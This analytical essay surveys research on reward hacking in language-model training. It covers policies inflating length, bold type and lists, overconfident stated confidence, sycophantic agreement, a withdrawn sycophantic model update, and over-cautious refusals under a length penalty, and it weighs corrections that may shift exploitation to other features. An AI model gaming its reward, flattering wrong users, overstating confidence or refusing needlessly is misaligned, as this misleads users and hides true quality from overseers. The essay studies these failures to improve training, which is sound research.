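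Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks when an answer has the target length L. A panel of simulated judges rated the resulting policies about as highly as those trained on a learned reward. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while those of the policy trained on the reward model averaged 230 tokens and won 58%. The judges may have been biased towards long answers, but that would have favoured the 230-token policy.

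As another check on quality, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a reward gain of 0.82 should mean winning about 69% of comparisons, and that the other two gains should mean winning 71% and 72%. The policies won 58%, 58% and 63%. This check is rough, because the simulated judges weren't the people who labelled the data and because applying the formula to the average reward gap doesn't give the average win probability, but all three policies won less often than predicted.

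The experiment doesn't show whether the answers left the training range. Responses in the preference data averaged 169 tokens for WebGPT, 236 for Stack and 45 for RLCD, so all three policies ended up above the average of their data. Their answers could still have been within the range, because a collection of long-form answers averaging 169 tokens almost certainly includes some of 256, the most the policy could write. Singhal and colleagues mention that the Stack policy tended to write without end after PPO, so the cap prevented the longer answers that would have made the experiment informative on this question.

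Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, came closer to the missing comparison. They trained a reward model on 700,000 preference pairs, in about 60% of which the chosen response was the longer one. When this model picked the best of eight responses from Gemma-2-9b-it, its picks averaged 3,072 characters. A second reward model's picks averaged 1,770 characters. Its training data included responses to unrelated prompts, to make length alone a poor predictor of which response was preferred. The paper plots the lengths of the training data in tokens and those of the selected responses in characters, and does not compare them directly.

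At 3,072 characters, or about 500 words, the selected responses were roughly three times as long as a typical preferred response. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 167 words for preferred responses in what appears to be the same collection of pairs. But the prompts were different, and a collection that large must contain plenty of 500-word answers.

There's also a hint that the reward for length fades. Under a normal distribution, the highest of 64 draws lies about two thirds further above the mean than the highest of 8, so a score that rose in a straight line with length should have made the winners noticeably longer at n = 64. Instead their average fell slightly, to 2,992 characters, while their win rate after a correction for length rose from 36.9% to 40.5%. The extra selection went into something other than length. (This reward model reads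 both responses together and picks one, so it doesn't have a single weight on length in the way that a linear head does.)

The more recent results are mixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used a reward model so biased towards length that it agreed with people only 25% of the time when they had preferred a much shorter answer. When they ran PPO against it, the policy's average length on AlpacaEval barely changed, going from 2,061 to 2,048. In the BiasReducer experiment, by contrast, Qwen3-4B's answers grew by a fifth. Both policies are small, and comparable figures for frontier models don't seem to be public. Several newer reward models penalise padding in maths, so for them length doesn't meet the condition that the score rises with the feature.

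### Formatting

Formatting is easier to control in experiments, because a researcher can remove bold type or bullet points from a response without changing the words. Zhang and colleagues made 200 such pairs for each kind of formatting and counted how often a reward model preferred the formatted version. ArmoRM preferred the version with bold type in 98% of pairs, but the version with lists in only 50.5%. FsfairX, another open reward model, preferred bold type in 95.5% of pairs and emojis in 15%. Bold type alone therefore raises the score, but evidently not every kind of formatting does.

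They then planted a bias. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, with every response containing the pattern removed, and added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had the pattern.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

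About 100 pairs, or 0.14%, were enough to move the reward model from no preference about lists to preferring them in more than two thirds of cases.

Policies exploited the planted bias readily. For these tests the reward model came from data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, so a little over 2% altogether. With best-of-256 sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. A policy fresh from supervised fine-tuning changed far more:

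| | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on pairs of its own responses, here ranked by the reward model. The offline version does this once. The iterative version collects new responses after each round and replaces the reference policy with the latest policy, so each round's penalty applies only to drift within that round. This probably explains part of why iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by about 99, while offline DPO multiplied them by about 12.

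The increase from 0.4% to 26.9% is an exaggeration of frequency. The gull in the egg experiments responded to one enormous egg, not to a large number of normal ones. An answer with a few bold words is well inside the range of the added pairs, however many such answers the policy writes. Testing whether formatting goes out of range would require counting the bold words or list items in each response and comparing the counts with those in the preference data. Zhang and colleagues report only whether a pattern is present.

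Their control condition deserves more attention on this point than they give it. The reward model trained without any added pairs had never seen bold type in its preference data, so any bold answer was outside the range of that data. It still preferred bold in 57.5% of 200 pairs, which is only just distinguishable from chance. Yet policies optimised against it also began using more bold and more lists.

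The reward model had almost no preference for lists (51%), so their use probably changed because answers with lists were also longer or better. A feature with no weight of its own still changes when it is correlated with the score. Some of the preference for bold may come from the underlying language model, which was trained on plenty of bold type before the reward model was trained on preference pairs. Either way, the strong, planted preferences are in range, and the preference that is clearly out of range is weak.

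It's hard to say how the quality of the iterative DPO policy's answers changed. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, but the judge is a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time. On tests with checkable answers, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.5% in grade-school maths and from 30.0% to 30.7% in harder maths, but fell from 63.4% to 62.8% in programming. The policy improved somewhat while learning to format, but nothing suggests that the formatting caused the improvement.

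Zhang and colleagues also give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred the better of two answers, then switched to the worse one once it had bold type or a list. This kind of comparison can test whether a cue outweighs quality, but two chosen examples from a general-purpose judge don't show that this happens in reward models.

### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked language models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning alone gave a fairly wide spread of ratings. After PPO or DPO, the ratings clustered at the top of the scale.

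One test of reward models added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response in pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the benchmark RewardBench. ArmoRM and a DPO-trained model used as a reward model consistently preferred a response with a high score to the same response with a low score, whether it was a chosen or a rejected response. When the rejected response had the high score and the chosen response had the low one, both models picked the rejected response much more often than they did without the scores.

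Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor responses that give one. A response that ends in "Confidence: 9" is therefore outside the training range, and the reward models prefer it to the same response ending in "Confidence: 2". Of the four exploits, only this one has both a clear preference and good reason to think that the stimulus was absent from the data, which makes it similar to the gull chicks' red rod.

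However, a confidence scale that stops at 10 leaves little room for exaggeration. The reward models have presumably learned to score confident prose above diffident prose, and they extend this to numbers. They are generalising to a new form of the cue, but the cue is no stronger than in ordinary confident writing. Leng and colleagues also didn't compare a poor response that included a confidence score of 10 with a good response that included no score, which would show whether the cue beats the best ordinary answer.

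The effect on trained policies is clearer. Standard PPO generally improved accuracy over the starting policy but increased the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the policy can't have learned to give high scores because the reward model rewarded them. The overconfidence must have carried over from something else that PPO changed, such as the tone of the prose.

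Leng and colleagues did a further run in which some prompts asked for a score. They trained one policy against the original reward model and another against a version that they had taught to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The second policy was better calibrated. Since both runs used the same prompts, the reward model must be responsible for at least part of the overconfidence. (It isn't the only possible cause, since a penalty on length can also make a policy overconfident.)

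### Flattery

The early evidence on flattery comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which analyzed the helpfulness data that Anthropic used to train its assistants. The researchers described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to predict which one people chose. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred the response that matched the user's beliefs and biases. They also preferred the truthful one, so a reward model trained on these data could favor either agreement or accuracy when the user was wrong.

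A team at Meta has since redone the analysis with a distinction that the earlier work lacked. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale, and its judgements about inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts on about 92% of test items. In three sets of human preferences, the preferred response was

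- more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9% in Anthropic's data;
- more agreeable in 28.4% and less agreeable in 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models;
- more agreeable in 15.8% and less agreeable in 14.3% in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

In the remaining pairs, the two responses agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. The datasets differed when agreement was inappropriate. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

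Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account that annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it. That seems right about annotators, but the small margins are less reassuring about reward models. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in two of the three datasets. In Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, one of which has synthetic preferences, the preferred response was the longer one 56% to 63% of the time, yet the resulting reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. This suggests that a slight preference in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. Agreement is harder to detect than length and is often deserved, so the same may not happen with flattery, but the small margins don't rule it out.

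The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The following month, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation fits a weighted sum in which one term grows at the expense of the rest, but the company gave it after the fact, without a published experiment that removes only the new signal.

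Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the judge and grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, emphasising a value had raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing it. Average agreement had risen by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 6, which is too small a shift to count as exaggeration. They had searched for values likely to produce flattery, whereas values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

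It's also unclear what an out-of-range amount of flattery would be. The highest step on the seven-step scale is explicit validation, which preference data already contain. One could count compliments per hundred words or grade how extravagant they are, but neither Meta's team nor OpenAI compared a trained policy with its preference data on either measure. Fein and colleagues' results also suggest that a reward for agreement is partly a reward for being right, so it's hard to vary agreement while holding everything else fixed.

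### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest account from a laboratory of a verbal habit that began with a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

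Part of this came from the prompt, which asked for playful language. But OpenAI also compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. As mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's outputs were then used in later supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4.

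A creature word is about as easy to add as a feature can be, and hardly anyone would argue that goblins make answers better. But the audit compared different outputs, so the ones with goblins may also have had a more playful style overall that deserved its higher score under that reward. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to replace "goblin" with a duller word in an otherwise unchanged response and score it again. The post also leaves out how often creatures appeared in whatever data or instructions shaped the reward. The case is still very good evidence that a policy can pick up a minor correlate of a reward and use it far outside the setting where it was rewarded.

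### Rival explanations

If people really prefer longer answers with lists, a reward model that scores those answers higher accurately reflects its data. Zhang and colleagues' counts from Chatbot Arena give some support for that preference. Preferred responses averaged 192 words against 160 for the others, 7.6% had bold type against 4.5%, and 38.8% had lists against 31.7%.

But the reward models favor length more strongly than their training data does. On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, yet length accounted for nearly all the reward that the policy gained. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during reward model training and found that the model learned little from most of them. It became confident mostly on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer one.

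Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation between score and length on Stack. The trained policy then wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. The imbalance in the data is therefore enough to explain the correlation on Stack but not on RLCD.

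A reward model that matches its annotators' judgments exactly within the training range can still overrate answers longer than those in that range, so this explanation doesn't rule out supernormal stimuli.

Longer answers can be better. Asked in one WebGPT question which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the policy picked paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why the magnet wouldn't work on glass, cups, or sand and salt. The new answer is several times as long. The extra length didn't make it correct, but a policy that has learned to spell out its reasons may well get more questions right.

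The length-only policies also support this reading. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy on WebGPT, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained for length won more with 118 tokens. Training had therefore changed the content as well as the length, and the KL penalty seems to have been needed for that. On RLCD, dropping the penalty let answers grow from 98 to 163 tokens, and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Moderate lengthening under a penalty improved quality somewhat, and only the growth beyond that looks like exploitation.

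The policy may have learned to write long answers before PPO began, which is the best explanation of Kim and colleagues' flat result. Their base model averaged 1,385 on the AlpacaEval length measure, and supervised fine-tuning alone raised that to 2,061. PPO with a reward model that strongly favored length then added nothing. When they replaced that reward model with one trained to score content separately from length, the average fell to 1,118 and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37%. So the original reward model may have maintained the habit without starting it.

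The same goes for formatting in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which used bold type in 42.8% of answers before Zhang and colleagues selected anything. Meta had already trained the model on preferences, though, so an earlier reward may be responsible. Prior use of bold can't explain the policy that went from using it in 0.4% of answers to 26.9%.

Some of the cause of flattery may lie outside training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points across 14 models. This increase was more than twice the effect of their grading instructions and involved no change in the reward.

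### Verdicts

| Exploit | Score rises with the feature alone | Beats the best ordinary response | Outside the training range | Quality fails to follow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | In older reward models; reversed in several newer ones | Not shown | Not tested; policy averages exceed data averages | Largely, on WebGPT | Plausible for older reward models, unproven |
| Formatting | Strongly for bold, unevenly for the rest | Two examples, with GPT-4 as judge | Only where researchers had removed it from the data, and there the preference was weak | Unclear | Ordinary bias that policies amplify in frequency |
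| Stated confidence | Yes | Not tested against a response with no score | Probably, for numerical scores | Yes, calibration gets worse | Nearest match, but with little room to exaggerate |
| Flattery | Sometimes; depends on the data and on whether the user is right | Not shown | Not tested | Yes, where the user is wrong | Ordinary bias |

The gap in the column on training range would be easy to fill for length and formatting. Zhang and colleagues have already counted words in four preference datasets, and counting the words in a trained policy's answers is no harder. The comparison should be between similar prompts, since 500 words is a normal length for an essay but far too long for an arithmetic answer. The upper limit of the range should be roughly the 99th percentile of the preference data rather than the maximum, because a single very long answer among 700,000 pairs would otherwise put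 almost any length in range.

A more decisive experiment would extend their method of removing a pattern from the data. Researchers would delete every response longer than 300 words, train a reward model on the rest, and optimise a policy against it with no cap on length. If the policy's answers cluster around 300 words, the reward for length does not extend beyond the range of the training data. If they run to 1,000 words and independent judges see no benefit, length meets the criteria for a supernormal stimulus that have not yet been tested.

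## What a policy does when one feature is removed from the reward

Optimisation shifts every feature that covaries with the score, so a policy that exploits length never changes length alone. Developers still tend to correct reward models one feature at a time, often starting with length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one spurious feature can push the policy towards another. They call this reward bias substitution and argue that the usual evaluations of a correction can't detect it.

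### Linear reliance

To measure how much a reward model depends on length, Lamparth and colleagues choose a list of text features φ, take a set of responses, and regress the scores r on the features. The regression weights are

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr],

and they call g the linear reliance. Unlike a correlation, a regression weight holds the other listed features fixed. For the invented reward model, a regression on correctness and length gives back the weights 2 and 0.5.

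A single-feature correction is any change to the reward that brings one entry of g closer to zero. The simplest subtracts gᵢφᵢ from every score. On the responses used in the regression, this makes gᵢ exactly zero and leaves the other entries unchanged.

The result depends on which features the regression includes. Suppose it omits correctness, and each extra hundred words is associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. The regression then estimates the weight on length as 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, and subtracting this from the actual weight of 0.5 leaves −0.2.

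How well a correction removes a feature also depends on which responses are scored. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 per hundred words up to 600 words and 0.8 per hundred words after that. Developers who check only answers under 600 words will subtract 0.5 per hundred words and find no remaining reliance on length. A policy that writes 1,000 words still gains 0.3 for every hundred words past 600. Lamparth and colleagues call this a gap between measurement and optimisation, because the policy can learn to write responses unlike the ones developers used to check the correction.

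### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They used four responses per prompt, each at most 256 tokens long. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points per hundred tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

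They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers. Each policy had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
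| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, the policy became slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused these changes. How often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user asked "are you sure?" didn't change significantly.

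Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful substitution, in which the policy stops exploiting length and exploits confidence instead. The evidence that the penalty did damage is good, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker.

Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little exploitation of length to remove. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, so a penalty of that size roughly cancelled the incentive to write more. The side effects there were small and mostly within the margin of error. The clear damage came at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. At that setting the reward favours short answers, which goes further than removing a bias towards length.

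Confidence also changed much less than accuracy. The gap between them widened by 19 percentage points, from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of those points. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With a thousand questions per seed, sampling error is too small to explain an interval that wide, so the four seeds must have given quite different results.

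Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing answers rather than wrong ones, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals. The calibration error should be at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.43 at λ = 8, but they report a calibration error of 0.41. So the two figures probably don't cover exactly the same responses. This would happen if some responses were counted as wrong but had no readable probability. The difference is small, and a count of unreadable answers would show how much it matters.

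The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues mention earlier runs by Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar length penalty to three larger policies. Those policies still got worse late in training and drifted towards over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples and didn't compare the policies' refusal rate with an unpenalised policy's.

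### Why shorter answers might sound more confident

The paper's appendix has a linear case that suggests a different explanation. Length and confidence are both spurious, each has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the correlation between them is ρ. The reward model gives length a weight of a and confidence a weight of b. By the Gaussian formula, optimisation moves average confidence by (b + ρa)/β. After a correction that removes the weight on length, it moves confidence by b/β. The correction therefore changes confidence by

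−ρa/β.

With a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the movements from the reference policy are:

| Correlation | Length, original reward | Length, corrected reward | Confidence, original reward | Confidence, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.76 | −0.24 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Removing the reward for length raises confidence only if longer answers tend to be less confident. If they tend to be more confident, the correction reduces both biases, and if length and confidence are independent, it leaves confidence unchanged. Under the corrected reward, confidence moves by 0.4 in every row because the reward for confidence is the same throughout. The correction removes only the effect that rewarding length had on confidence through the correlation between length and confidence.

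The weight b doesn't appear in the formula for the change, so confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model had no preference for confident answers, as long as shorter answers were more confident to begin with. Shorter answers seem likely to be more confident, since hedges take up words. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B favours unhedged answers, but that preference alone didn't raise stated confidence in the run without a penalty.

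Lamparth and colleagues could separate the two explanations by training the same policy on the length penalty alone. If confidence rose and accuracy fell as before, the reward model's preference for confidence wouldn't be needed to explain the result. They suggest another check, regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence among responses of similar length. That would show whether confidence earns reward, but not whether this reward caused the change.

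They also found a negative correlation between length and sycophancy. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt, presumably because criticism takes more explaining than approval. Given this correlation, a penalty on length would increase endorsement in the linear case. The GRPO experiment doesn't test this, because giving in to "are you sure?" is a different behaviour from approving of someone's conduct.

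### Outcomes that look the same on the checking data

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. They check whether average true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

- **Success:** quality rises and no other spurious feature moves. If one does move, they call the success contaminated.
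- **Substitution:** another spurious feature moves and quality stays the same or falls.
- **Overcorrection:** quality falls and no other spurious feature moves.
- **No effect:** neither quality nor any other spurious feature changes.

There is a proof that no score computed on the checking data can always tell success, substitution and overcorrection apart. This holds for accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them, even if the developers know the true quality of every response in the data.

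The proof constructs four situations that differ only in the reference policy. In all of them the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, true quality is the last term, and the correction deletes length. The three features are independent in the checking data. Since the checking data, the scores and the correction are identical, every test on those data gives the same result. But the four reference policies have different correlations between the features. With β = 0.5, the correction has these effects:

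| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the row for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in another spurious feature as substitution whether it rises or falls, but a policy that becomes less confident isn't replacing one exploit with another. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, confidence rises by 1 and the test results on the checking data are the same.

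The theorem shows that the data used to check a reward model can mislead, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy is therefore still useful for choosing between reward models, but it's a poor basis for claiming that a particular correction worked.

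Developers can also get around the theorem if the checking data consist of the reference policy's own responses. By weighting each response in proportion to exp(r/β), they can estimate, without training the optimised policy, how it would behave. This works when most of the optimised policy's responses are ones the reference policy also produces fairly often. It is least reliable for the rare, exaggerated responses that matter for a comparison with supernormal stimuli.

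Otherwise, developers have to examine the optimised policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature in both is enough to identify the outcome, though this result is nearly true by definition. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second reference policy.

However, a feature's average can stay the same even when the policy's behavior changes, for example if the policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones. The practical version of the classification can also produce false alarms, because it counts a change as redirection if any one feature moves by more than its margin of error. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there's a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have moved when none has.

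By these criteria, none of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has enough evidence to count as a success. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those cases come from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Another twelve improved the policy, but their developers didn't report enough about other spurious features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen have no measurement of the trained policy's true quality. Nobody in the survey measured the policy's confidence after a correction. The survey therefore shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed, but not how often it happened.

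### Two earlier corrections for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separate length from quality while training the reward model. They put two reward heads on the same hidden state and fit the sum of their scores to the preference data. An extra term in the loss,

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L),

pushes the quality head's score r_Q to be uncorrelated with length L and the length head's score r_L to follow it. They then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

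ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. The evaluation compared win rates at similar average lengths for policies trained with many different settings, using a language model as the main judge. ODIN did better than the original reward model with a plain length penalty. This is a stronger test than accuracy on fixed pairs because it uses the trained policies' own answers, but it measures only length and the judge's preference, so a policy that won more comparisons by sounding more certain would also have done well.

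*ODIN* also points out that the covariance between reward and length changes during reinforcement learning as the policy's responses change. A fixed penalty that removes the correlation at the start may therefore be too large or too small later.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct scores after the reward model has produced them. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving more weight to the closest ones, and subtract the fitted value from the score. The fitted values across all lengths form a curve, so the method can correct a length bias that levels off. Because it assumes that the bias depends only on length, it can't correct one that applies only to wrong answers.

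The method needs no retraining and processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. Over 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a fixed length penalty. Its effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22. When Huang and colleagues used the calibrated scores to train policies with DPO, the length-controlled win rate improved in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tried.

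Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the calibration with the five reward models and the best-of-n test that Fein and colleagues had used for their probe. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, the results were much worse:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation, before | AlpacaEval correlation, after | GSM8K correlation, before | GSM8K correlation, after | AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected |
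|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 | 51.2% |

The likely reason is that the calibration fits one curve to all prompts. Suppose that answers to simple questions average 100 words and score 1, answers to complex questions average 300 words and score 3, and length makes no difference among answers to the same question. The fitted curve rises by 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting it makes the overall correlation zero, but among answers to the same question, each extra 100 words now lowers the score by 1 point. On GSM8K the error goes the other way, probably because problems that need long solutions are harder and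 get lower scores. The curve then falls with length, and subtracting it creates a reward for longer solutions. ODIN may have a similar weakness, since it computes its correlations over batches that mix prompts.

The effect on quality was smaller. Win rates fell slightly below 50% for two reward models and rose slightly above it for two others. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of the solutions that AllenAI's model selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended up penalizing length the most on AlpacaEval and also had the best win rate, so a reward model's correlation with length, even within prompts, isn't a good measure of how well it selects responses.

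Lamparth and Fein helped devise the probe that did better in this comparison, and its construction within prompts suits a test within prompts. They also ran the calibration at one standard strength without tuning it, although Huang and colleagues had found that a correction about 40% stronger worked best on RewardBench. A stronger correction would probably have made the penalties within prompts worse, so the lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

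These failures came from the correction for length itself. They aren't examples of bias substitution, as nobody measured confidence, formatting or flattery in the selected answers. The re-evaluation shows that a correction can pass a check on pooled data and still give the wrong incentive to a policy that is choosing between answers to the same prompt.

### When cues compete

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "optimization pressure", which suggests a fixed quantity that must go elsewhere when developers block one outlet. Whether this is right depends on what limits the optimization.

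We can add confidence to the earlier example of independent quality and length, as a third independent feature with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, quality still rises by 2 and confidence rises by 1 whether or not length is rewarded, because each feature moves until a further change would add more to its own KL penalty than to the reward.

Best-of-64 is different because the number of samples is fixed. The winning response scores about 2.34 standard deviations above the average, whichever features the score includes.

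| | Length rewarded | Length not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in quality | 1.25 | 2.09 |
| Rise in confidence | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Rise in length | 5.6 | 0 |

Removing length from the reward strengthens selection on both remaining features, in proportion to how much each contributes to the score. Here that mostly helps, because quality has twice the weight of confidence. If most of the remaining variation in score came from spurious features, selection on those would strengthen the most. GRPO is somewhere between the two cases because it has a KL penalty but, in its standard form, also divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Removing one source of variation therefore amplifies the others.

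With an additive reward, removing the reward for length doesn't remove the reward for confidence, so a policy with a fixed amount of optimisation should use more of it on confidence. Similarly, an ethologist who makes every dummy egg the normal size doesn't reduce the gull's response to speckling. A configural reward could behave differently. If a confident tone earned reward only in long answers, a policy that stopped writing long answers would also get less reward for sounding confident.

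The GRPO experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because a correlation between brevity and confidence could produce the same result under either kind of reward. The policy's average confidence also rose by only 0.03, to 0.84 on a scale that ends at 1.

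## Bounded rewards and rewards that depend on combinations of features

Corrections for length, hedging or formatting affect only the features that a developer has thought to correct. A bound on the score should cover more, because it limits the reward a policy can gain by exaggerating any feature. Rewards that depend on combinations of features address a different weakness, which is that a policy can offset the lower score for a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

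### Where the bound goes

A developer can bound the total score or bound what each feature adds to it. The table shows both methods applied to the invented reward model, in which a correct answer earns 2 points and each hundred words earns 0.5. The squashed total is σ(score − 3), where 3 is the score of a correct 200-word answer and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the last column, length stops earning credit at 300 words.

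| Response | Raw score | Total squashed | Length credit capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 words | 3.5 | 0.622 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, 300 words | 1.5 | 0.182 | 1.5 |
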